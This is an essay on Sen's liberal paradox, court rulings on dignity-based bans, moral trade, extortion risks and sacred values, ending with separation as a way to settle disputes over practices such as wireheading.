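A veto over one's own life seems the most modest kind, and liberals want everybody to have one. The economist Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even two such vetoes can cause trouble once people care how others live. He considered rules that take everyone's preferences and pick out the best outcome for society, and he set three conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must work whatever preferences people have.
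- *The weak Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people must each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes. For example, if everything else stays the same, it is up to me whether I sleep on my back or my front.

No rule can meet all three. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

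| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The trouble appears in three steps:

1. If Prude isn't reading the book, whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. If Lewd isn't reading it, whether Prude reads it is Prude's business. He would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
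3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the judge picks, one of the conditions ranks another above it. Giving up on a ranking doesn't help. The judge could instead strike out every outcome that loses one of these comparisons, but as Geist (2009) explains in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, she would then strike out all three. The ranking can also be circular when the two men's rights concern different objects, as in Geist's version with four outcomes, where one person has the final say between two of them and the other between the remaining two.

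A commenter on Holbo's post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) suggested replacing the book with a ham sandwich. In this version, both men are Jewish or Muslim. Lewd wants Prude to eat the sandwich and discover that ham tastes good. Prude has a selfless purity objection and would rather eat it himself than see Lewd polluted.

### Replies to Sen

Robert Nozick replied that rights should not be part of the ranking. Each person exercises his rights as he likes, which settles some features of the world. Society then ranks whatever is still open, "if there are any choices left to make!" (quoted in Chang). On this view, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, which leaves society nothing to rank.

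This removes the contradiction by giving up the Pareto principle, since both men would have preferred the opposite outcome. Kaplow and Shavell object to any principle that sometimes leaves everyone worse off in their own view. The same objection applies to a moral veto on grounds of purity. Suppose a hospital can only be built on holy ground, and every believer, after much anguish, would rather have the hospital. A procedural veto would do no damage because nobody would use it, but an absolute prohibition would still forbid the building, against the wishes of everyone it affects.

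In a 1975 paper, Julian Blau blamed the problem on meddlesome preferences. Prude ranks nobody reading the book first, reading it himself second, and Lewd reading it last. The choice that is his own business is between his first and second options, while the choice between nobody reading it and Lewd reading it is between his first and last. He therefore cares more about what Lewd reads than about what he reads himself, and Lewd's ranking has the same pattern. With two people, the circle can arise only if both meddle in this way, but with three or more it can arise even if nobody does.

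One remedy is to disregard meddlesome preferences when checking whether everybody agrees. Chang notes that the conflict would disappear if the Pareto principle counted only preferences about people's own lives. But the judge would then have to ask why people want what they want. Geist points out that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading a dangerous book, which would be concern for other people rather than nosiness. A judge might discover the motive by questioning Prude, but a rule that looks only at rankings can't.

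Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, found that no circle can arise if each person's preferences about her own private affairs are independent of everything else. Prude, for instance, would have to prefer leaving the book alone even when this meant that Lewd read it. Under a much weaker condition, the probability of a circle approaches one as the number of features that are nobody's private business grows. That is discouraging for a large society with many shared affairs, but the probability depends on assumptions about how preferences are distributed, and real people's preferences vary less than randomly generated ones.

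Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham tried to avoid the problem by redefining liberalism. They argued that there is no general presumption in favour of individual choice when it affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box". It would protect people's freedom only as long as nobody objected, so it would offer no defence of privacy or the rights of minorities. Hart had made much the same objection to a right to be spared distress at what others do.

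Jonathan Riley, who writes on Mill, gave a different answer in 2006. He would apply the Pareto principle to the choice of a general code of rights, and to the choices individuals make within that code, but would not let it override the code in particular cases. Prude and Lewd would first agree on rules about who may decide what people read. Neither knows which books will come up, so each has reason to want to choose their own reading. Lewd then reads the book, whatever preference the two share about it. This approach is sensible, but it works only if people choosing a code want liberty more than they want to control each other. If everybody in a town sincerely preferred a code that banned ham, Riley would have to explain why a liberal code was still best.

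Allan Gibbard proposed that people may waive their rights, which would let Prude and Lewd make a deal. Sen doubted that any rule could guarantee freedom, and Econlib quotes his conclusion that the guarantee lies in "developing values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices". If he is right, people's veto over their own lives is safest when they rarely want to go beyond persuading each other.

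### A man thrown for money

Courts can't wait for people's preferences to improve before deciding whether dignity or morality can justify forbidding a practice that every participant has agreed to, and they have reached different conclusions.

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, began performing in French discotheques, where he wore protective clothing and customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of the shows. Wackenheim and the company that organised the shows challenged the ban, and in 1992 an administrative court in Versailles sided with them because the show had not threatened public order.

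The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed that decision in 1995. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor may ban a show that violates it even if local conditions don't make the show especially dangerous. It found that using a disabled person as a projectile, and presenting him as disabled, violated dignity by its very purpose. The court upheld the ban even though it accepted that the organisers had taken safety precautions and that Wackenheim took part freely and for pay.

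Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that there was little work in France for people like him, and that his dignity consisted in having a job. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002) the committee ruled against him, but it considered only whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. It found that the ban did not, because they were the only people who could be thrown in this way and France had an objective reason for the ban. It acknowledged that France might also have grounds to ban other activities that it still allowed. The ruling let France ban the shows but did not say that every country must.

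The Conseil d'État's reasoning is hard to classify. If customers who throw one man with dwarfism learn to despise others who have it, the objection is about harm to those others, and Wackenheim's consent doesn't answer it. But the court did not ask for evidence that this happened. If the objection is that he has a right he can't waive, it is odd that he had to go to court against the authorities protecting it. The remaining possibility is that the show is degrading whether or not it harms anyone, which is close to a purity objection.

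### Playing at killing

In 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns at targets, some of them on other players' jackets. Local people had protested, and the city's police authority prohibited games in which players shot at human beings, calling this "playing at killing". The German courts agreed that a commercial game of simulated killing offended against human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects.

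Omega argued that the ban interfered with its freedom to buy services from another member state, since a British firm supplied the game, which was legal in Britain. In 2004 the European Court of Justice upheld the ban. It said that a state may restrict trade on public policy grounds only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The court accepted that protecting dignity was such an interest, and that Germany could protect it even though other countries had a different idea of what dignity required. It also found that the ban went no further than necessary, because Bonn had banned only the version in which people shot at each other and Omega could keep its fixed targets.

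Nobody in Omega's laserdrome lost status. The players had all paid to be there, they shot at each other on equal terms, and nobody was hurt. The court didn't rely on the possibility that the game makes people more violent. So the Omega case is a better example than Wackenheim's of a court allowing a ban on a practice that has no victim. Deferring to Germany also did little harm, because the players lost only one form of entertainment, whereas Wackenheim lost his job.

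### Cloning at UNESCO

In November 1997, a few months after Kass published his essay on repugnance, UNESCO adopted its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Under Article 11, states should not permit practices contrary to human dignity, such as human reproductive cloning. The declaration is not legally binding. According to an earlier article, dignity requires people to respect each person's uniqueness and not to reduce anyone to their genetic characteristics.

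UNESCO's reasoning is weak as it stands, because identical twins share a genome and nobody thinks either of them less unique or less dignified for it. UNESCO could have relied on safety instead, since the scientists who made Dolly got only one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. That would have been a strong welfare objection to trying the same with people, but unlike the ground UNESCO chose, it would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

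The consensus against cloning babies depended on keeping the ban narrow. In 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a declaration that asked states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Several states that voted against it, including the United Kingdom, also condemned cloning babies but wanted to let scientists clone embryos for research.

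### A bedroom in Houston

In September 1998, Houston police responding to a false report of a man with a gun entered John Lawrence's flat and said they found him having sex with another man, Tyron Garner. A Texas law made this a crime for two people of the same sex. The police held the men overnight, and a court fined each of them $200. The state argued that the law promoted morality, and did not claim that the men had hurt anyone.

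In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the six, accepted that many people condemned homosexual conduct out of deep religious and ethical conviction, but said the question was whether a majority could use the criminal law to impose that view on everyone else. He adopted an earlier judge's statement that a majority's traditional belief that a practice is immoral is not reason enough to prohibit it. He also noted that the case did not involve children, coercion, public conduct or prostitution.

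Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the decision meant the end of all morals legislation, and that laws against bigamy, adult incest and obscenity would have no foundation. The Court's reasoning gave some support to his argument, but American states still punish bigamy and adult incest. Some of those laws may survive because they also protect people from harm, and so don't depend on moral disapproval.

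### What made a ban acceptable

The four decisions are easier to compare side by side.

| Decision | Practice | Reason for or against the ban | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseil d'État (1995) and UN committee (2002) | Throwing a man with dwarfism | Dignity is part of public order | It covered shows for an audience |
| European Court of Justice (2004) | Shooting at people with lasers | Dignity is a fundamental value in Germany | It left other laser games alone |
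| UNESCO (1997) | Cloning babies | Dignity requires respect for uniqueness | It left other genetic research alone |
| US Supreme Court (2003) | Sex between men at home | Moral disapproval is not enough | The court struck the law down |

One difference between the cases is that the discotheque and the laserdrome were businesses open to the public, while the flat was a home. A judge might reasonably think that a city has some say in what businesses offer the public and almost none in what adults do in bed. Neither consent nor harm was the deciding factor, since Wackenheim and the laser players had consented as fully as Lawrence and Garner, and none of the bans rested on evidence of harm.

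The bans also placed different burdens on the people subject to them. Texas criminalized something central to gay men's lives and left them no lawful alternative. The European judges checked that Omega had one. The French court should have asked what else Wackenheim could do for a living, but it didn't, which makes his case harder to judge.

Appeals to dignity supported opposite conclusions in the French and Texas cases. In the French case, dignity was something Wackenheim could betray by his own choices. Kennedy treated it as a reason to let people make their own choices, writing that adults may enter such relationships in private and "still retain their dignity as free persons".

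The bans also came about differently. The European court deferred to a commitment to human dignity that Germans had put at the head of their constitution after the Nazi period, while the Texas law rested only on a majority's disapproval. That makes the German ban more respectable, but a constitution is also the work of a majority, and the people who wrote it can be wrong about what dignity forbids.

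### Bans on what a minority treasures

None of these limits protects a minority if the majority sees nothing of value in what it wants to ban. The ban can then pass even if the minority loses more than the majority gains, because every vote counts equally however much the voter cares. Suppose 100 people vote on a practice that 60 find mildly distasteful and 40 treasure. Each of the 60 gains 1 from a ban, and each of the 40 loses 10. The ban passes 60 to 40, although the minority loses 400 in total and the majority gains only 60.

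A series of such votes can make everyone worse off, even if everyone votes in good conscience. Suppose there are ten practices. Each of the 100 people treasures one and dislikes the other nine, and each practice has ten people who treasure it. All ten bans pass by 90 votes to 10. Each person gains 1 from each of the nine bans on practices she dislikes and loses 50 from the ban on her own, so she ends up 41 worse off than with no bans.

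This gives people with unusual tastes a reason to tolerate each other, but it gives none to someone whose own tastes offend nobody. He gains from all ten bans and loses nothing. If most voters are like him, the minorities can't protect themselves by agreeing to leave each other alone, and must rely on a constitution or on the majority's good will.

Such conflicts may grow, because people have so far done little to work out what they value. Forethought compares them to walkers who start from the same spot. Whichever way each one goes, they are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

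The futures that some people treasure most may be the ones that others find most repulsive. A ban on repulsive practices could remove far more value in the future than it would today. It would also be more tempting then, since most voters would have no use for what they were banning.

A ban can also change what people believe, which makes it harder to discover that the ban was a mistake. Mill wanted the British to send missionaries to the Mormons but not interfere with their marriages. The US government applied intense pressure instead, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that plural marriage should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of plural marriage. Perhaps they are right, but their disapproval is poor evidence that the government was right, because the pressure might have been just as likely to produce it if the government had been wrong. If a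 majority banned engineered bliss before anyone had tried it, their grandchildren might well agree with the ban, and nobody would have the experience that could correct them.

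## Settling the dispute by payment or separation

A ban settles a dispute in favour of whichever side has more votes. The group that wants to wirehead its region and the critics who find this degrading could instead bargain, without anyone having to decide who is right.

### A price that suits both sides

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of what animals suffer on modern farms. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they care about far more, and neither has to change the other's mind. Ord calls this moral trade, and his definition includes deals in which only one side gains morally, such as Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat.

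The critics could pay the group in the same way. Suppose the group gets 10 from wireheading its region and 8 from building ordinary towns there, which nobody condemns. The critics lose 5 if the wireheading goes ahead. These are amounts of resources, so a loss of 5 means the critics would pay up to 5 to prevent it. The group loses 2 by switching, so any payment between 2 and 5 leaves both sides better off. If the critics pay 3, the group ends up with 11 instead of 10, and the critics lose 3 instead of 5.

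The bargain avoids comparing purity with happiness on one scale, because each side only has to rank the options by its own standards. But if the critics would give up only 1 to stop the wireheading, it goes ahead. They may still be right to object, and perhaps 1 is all they can spare.

Someone also has to decide who holds the right at the start, so a judge who leaves the matter to bargaining still decides who must pay whom. If the critics could forbid wireheading, the group would offer at most 2 for permission, and the critics would refuse anything below 5. The group would build towns, as in the first bargain, but it would have 8 instead of 11 and the critics would pay nothing.

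Ord accepts that a trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he expects this to be uncommon if people of all views take part. If the group were torturing minds, for example, a payment that satisfied the critics would not help the victims. The judge should therefore deal with welfare and rights objections first.

### Paying people not to do what they never wanted

Now suppose the group values wireheading at only 7. Left alone, it would build towns, which it values at 8. But it knows the critics would pay up to 5 to prevent wireheading, so it threatens to wirehead anyway.

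| Outcome | Group | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat, and the group builds towns | 8 | 0 |
| The critics pay 4, and the group builds towns | 12 | −4 |
| The critics refuse, and the group wireheads the region | 7 | −5 |

The critics do better to pay than to let the group carry out its threat, but they would be better off if the group had never thought of making it. They might refuse, expecting the group to back down, since it would then gain 1 by building towns after all. To make the threat believable, the group has to bind itself, for example by handing the region to machines that will start wireheading unless the money arrives. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help honest traders trust each other. The same technology could presumably make threats more believable.

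The critics may be unable to tell an honest trader from an extortionist, because a group that values wireheading at 7 will say that it values it at 10. Ord calls the missing ingredient counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Suppose a fraction *f* of the groups asking for money really would wirehead their regions, and the critics pay each group 3. They save 2 on every honest group and lose 3 on every pretender, so paying is worthwhile only if

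2*f* − 3(1 − *f*) > 0,

which means that more than 60% of the groups must be honest. Offering money may also lower that percentage by attracting pretenders.

Ord gives the example of someone who takes up eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He doubts that such incentives could make moral trade harmful overall, because people who noticed this behavior would stop making offers. That is a fair answer where the objector makes the offer, but it doesn't help much when the other side makes the first demand and has already committed itself to continuing unless it is paid.

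Moorhouse and MacAskill take the danger seriously, though they say that they have not studied it closely and that people are reluctant to publish on it, since learning about threats may make them more common. They give several reasons for concern:

- On many moral views bad things weigh more than good things, and some bad things may be much cheaper to create than anything that would make up for them. If so, people who carried out threats with a small share of all resources could destroy most of the future's value.
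- People with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.
- It isn't obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

People who care about purity are especially easy to extort, because offending them can cost so little. Anyone with about $13,000 for a memorial flight can threaten a person who believes that any human ashes defile the Moon, whereas threatening a utilitarian with a great loss requires the means to cause a great deal of suffering. If fifty people each threaten to send a capsule, and one capsule defiles the Moon as thoroughly as fifty do, paying forty-nine of them to stay away achieves nothing unless the last also agrees, so the last can demand nearly everything the objector would give.

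Religious communities have faced this problem before. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, forbade communities to ransom captives for more than their value, or to buy Torah scrolls from non-Jews at more than the usual price. The rabbis of the Talmud discussed whether the rule on captives was meant to protect communities from ruin or to discourage kidnappers. Under a similar rule, the critics would pay the group only what it gives up by switching, which is 2 if it values wireheading at 10 and nothing if it values it at 7. The critics would still need evidence of how much the group values wireheading, and the best available is probably what it was building before anybody mentioned money.

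### Prude gives up his right

A person can also bargain with her rights. Gibbard's answer to Sen's puzzle about Prude and Lewd, published in 1974, is that a right should not count when its holder would do better to waive it. Prude would then reason as follows:

1. If I use my right not to read the book, it will be left for Lewd.
2. Lewd will then use his right to read it.
3. I would rather read it myself than let that happen, so my right does me no good here and I should waive it.

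Once Prude waives his right, his preference for leaving the book unread no longer places "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it" in the social ranking. The ranking is then no longer circular, and "Prude reads it", which both men prefer to Lewd's reading it, comes first.

But Prude has a reason to cheat. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would most like not to read it either, so somebody has to check that Prude does. One commenter on Holbo's post pointed out that if Lewd broke his promise a week later, the state would have to fine him, and jail him if he didn't pay. The commenter thought a liberal state should refuse to enforce some contracts, while Holbo replied that liberals have always accepted that the state will enforce some stupid ones. Holbo is right that the contract doesn't contradict liberalism. But enforcing it would require officials to watch what two men read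 at home, which is the kind of intrusion their rights were meant to prevent. Two friends who trust each other could keep the bargain without the state.

Waiving rights also does little for someone who thinks a moon is holy. Prude can give up his right because it is his, and if he thinks the book defiles whoever reads it, he can accept the defilement in Lewd's place. The critic can promise not to interfere with the builders in return for something, but she would still consider the moon just as holy, so she may feel that she has sold something she didn't own.

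### Whether people will trade what they hold sacred

Most Americans seem willing to trade across a moral divide when the terms are mild. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft, reports a survey of 2,244 Americans. Pelc asked them to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and a stranger was about to give $100 to the opposing one. Respondents could agree to have both sums sent to a charity instead. Of those asked about Democrats and Republicans, 86% accepted, as did 73% of those asked about abortion. In a second survey of 2,139 partisans, days before the 2024 presidential election, 83% accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% against 88%), and among believers, those for whom religion mattered more were less willing.

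When Pelc asked respondents in the first survey for their main reservation, 4% of those offered the party deal and 12% of those offered the abortion deal said they would be betraying their beliefs. More (27% and 23%, respectively) said they didn't trust the stranger. Telling people beforehand that members of Congress trade votes made them less willing to make a deal, although Pelc had expected the opposite.

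These deals were hypothetical and required little of people. Nobody had to tolerate an abortion clinic or close one. The money would have gone to a good cause, and each person could think that the opposing donations would have cancelled out anyway.

Psychologists have found that people resist a trade much more when one side is sacred and the other is money. In 2000 Philip Tetlock and four colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off. Participants were outraged if the administrator didn't fund the transplant, and they thought worse of him for deliberating at length even if he saved Johnny. When he had to choose between two dying children, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, they thought better of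 him for taking his time.

Such experiments mostly used North American students and invented cases. Participants also gave way fairly easily, and some researchers concluded that their values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, therefore surveyed people involved in a real dispute: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees as absolutists, meaning that they would refuse compromise however much their people stood to gain.

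Each participant then received one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only a painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and the third added a sacrifice by the other side that brought no material gain. The table shows one of the two experiments in each group.

| Participants | Compromise | Added benefit | Added sacrifice by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
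| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

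The added benefit made people who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In two of the experiments the added benefit was a life free of war or violence rather than cash, and absolutists reacted the same way.

The other side's sacrifice had the opposite effect. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and it cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. The sacrifices did not make participants noticeably more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence can't explain these reductions.

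The participants were reacting to imaginary deals, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find the effect they had predicted. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, including Atran and Ginges, later reported a similar backfire among the minority of Iranians who considered their country's nuclear programme sacred (2010). In a 2018 piece for Library of Social Science, Atran says the same of Indonesians, Indians and Afghans. But members of the original team took part in all this research, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Atran and Axelrod note in *Reframing Sacred Values* that their own surveys in the region at least sampled the public at random, instead of relying on American student volunteers.

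*What Sustains Wars* goes further and concludes that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, give some reason to doubt this. In the spring of 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank peace deals that combined eight changes, including land swaps, a divided capital and a new allocation of water. On average, both peoples preferred 55 of the 256 possible deals to the status quo. The statistical model assumes that people can trade one change for another, and an average can hide a minority who would accept none of the deals. The survey also predates the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza. Its results are compatible with those of Ginges and colleagues, because most people may be willing to bargain even when a large minority regards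 the bargain as a betrayal, and in some conflicts that minority is large enough to wreck it.

### When the money is the insult

Tetlock's participants and the absolutists objected to setting a price on something. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth called a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. Often people object only to the payment, as with kidneys, which Americans may give away but not sell. Roth helped design exchanges in which two patients whose willing donors are poor matches swap donors, so both get kidneys without anyone being paid.

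More people might accept payment if it saved enough lives. In 2019 Julio Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis asked 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors. Many supported or opposed it regardless of how many transplants it would bring, but about 18% would switch to supporting it if the gain was large enough. Respondents especially disliked patients paying donors directly. That looks more like a worry about fairness than about defilement, since rich patients could outbid poor ones.

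Offering payment can even lead people to refuse something they would have accepted without it. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss district whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and just over half said yes. When the residents were offered yearly compensation, only about a quarter did. Some had apparently seen accepting the site as a public duty, and they may have felt that the offer implied they could be bought.

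In the doctoral thesis *Money, markets and meaning*, Lis-Clarke (2026) distinguishes several ways in which selling something may be wrong because of what that thing means. Selling it might express a bad attitude towards it, make it harder for people to value it in other ways, or change it into something worth less. Critics of such arguments, including Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, reply that the meaning of money varies between cultures and that people can revise it. Lis-Clarke thinks neither side can win in general, because the answer depends on the case.

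Brennan and Jaworski are right that offering money is insulting only by convention. But the same is true of a rude gesture, and a visitor who has learned that the gesture is rude can't excuse it by pointing out that its meaning is conventional. If NASA had offered the Navajo Nation money for permission to fly ashes to the Moon, Nygren might reasonably have thought that NASA had not understood his objection.

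This kind of insult is most likely when someone pays the objectors to tolerate the practice. Believers who spend their own money to protect something holy rarely think they have put a price on it. So the critics' payment of 3 to the group may offend nobody, though it encourages threats. A payment from the group to the critics would avoid that problem, but it could insult sincere critics and would reward people for pretending to be appalled.

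People who refuse money for something they hold sacred may accept something else of that kind. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers that Israel should apologise for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, and that the two sides could then negotiate over the right of return. Ord suggests that moral traders might use a currency that buys only moral services, partly to ease people's anxiety about exchanging the sacred for the ordinary. The group that wants a sacred moon could offer to give up something it holds equally dear. The critics may still refuse, but they would have less reason to feel the group was trying to buy them.

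### Living apart

The two sides could also agree to live apart. In 1555, after years of war between Catholics and Lutherans, the Peace of Augsburg let each prince of the Holy Roman Empire choose between the two faiths for his own territory. Subjects who couldn't accept his choice had the right to leave. Each side still considered the other's worship an abomination, but the settlement held, with interruptions, for about sixty years. It did not cover Calvinists, whose numbers grew, and their exclusion was one of the grievances behind the Thirty Years' War.

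Whether separation satisfies a critic depends on what she minds.

| What the critic minds | Distance | Secrecy | Agreed zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing about it | Helps | Yes, while it lasts | Helps |
| Her own people doing it | Yes, if her people stay away | No | Yes |
| Its happening in a holy place | No | No | Only if the place is in her zone |
| How much of it there is | No | No | Only if the agreement sets a limit |
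| Its happening at all | No | No | No |

Critics who care only about what their own people do are the easiest to satisfy. Pelc describes a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep his holy days. Neither thinks the other ought to observe his, and each is better off because they differ. Many rules about food and dress are similar, and believers who think the rules bind only themselves can live next door to people who break them.

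Disputes over holy places are harder to settle, because two groups may revere the same one. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods. Each may find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other. Sometimes rivals can divide a place or take turns. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims use separate parts of the building over the Cave of the Patriarchs, and each side has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. This works to the extent that both want to pray there, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the other side's prayers defile the cave.

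Forethought argues that some people's views are so easily satisfied that giving them even a small share of all resources would bring them close to the best future they can imagine. A community that reveres one moon may have such a view. Others could leave that moon alone without being paid or threatened.

Secrecy is the easiest form of separation, but it works badly with the other remedies. A critic who has paid the group not to wirehead its region needs inspectors to check that it has kept its word. Even if she hasn't paid, she may want inspectors to look for cruelty. She could agree that they will report only torture. This would suit someone who minds knowing about wireheading more than she minds it happening, and nobody would be deceiving her, because she has agreed not to ask.

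Zones may not stay separate. The Mormons settled in a remote desert, but a railway reached Utah in 1869, two decades before they gave up plural marriage. Zones also don't help children born in the wrong one unless those children can find out how other people live and are free to leave. And a group can still threaten to do something vile inside its own zone unless it is paid, so an agreement on zones should also ban such demands.

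No boundary satisfies a critic who thinks wireheading is degrading wherever it happens. She may still sign a separation agreement because the alternative is a war or a vote she would lose. If so, she should bargain over how much wireheading it allows, for example by offering the wireheads a more convenient galaxy in return for a limit on their number. Such a limit gains her something if she thinks a thousand wireheads are worse than ten, but if she thinks one is as bad as a thousand, only a limit of zero is worth anything to her.
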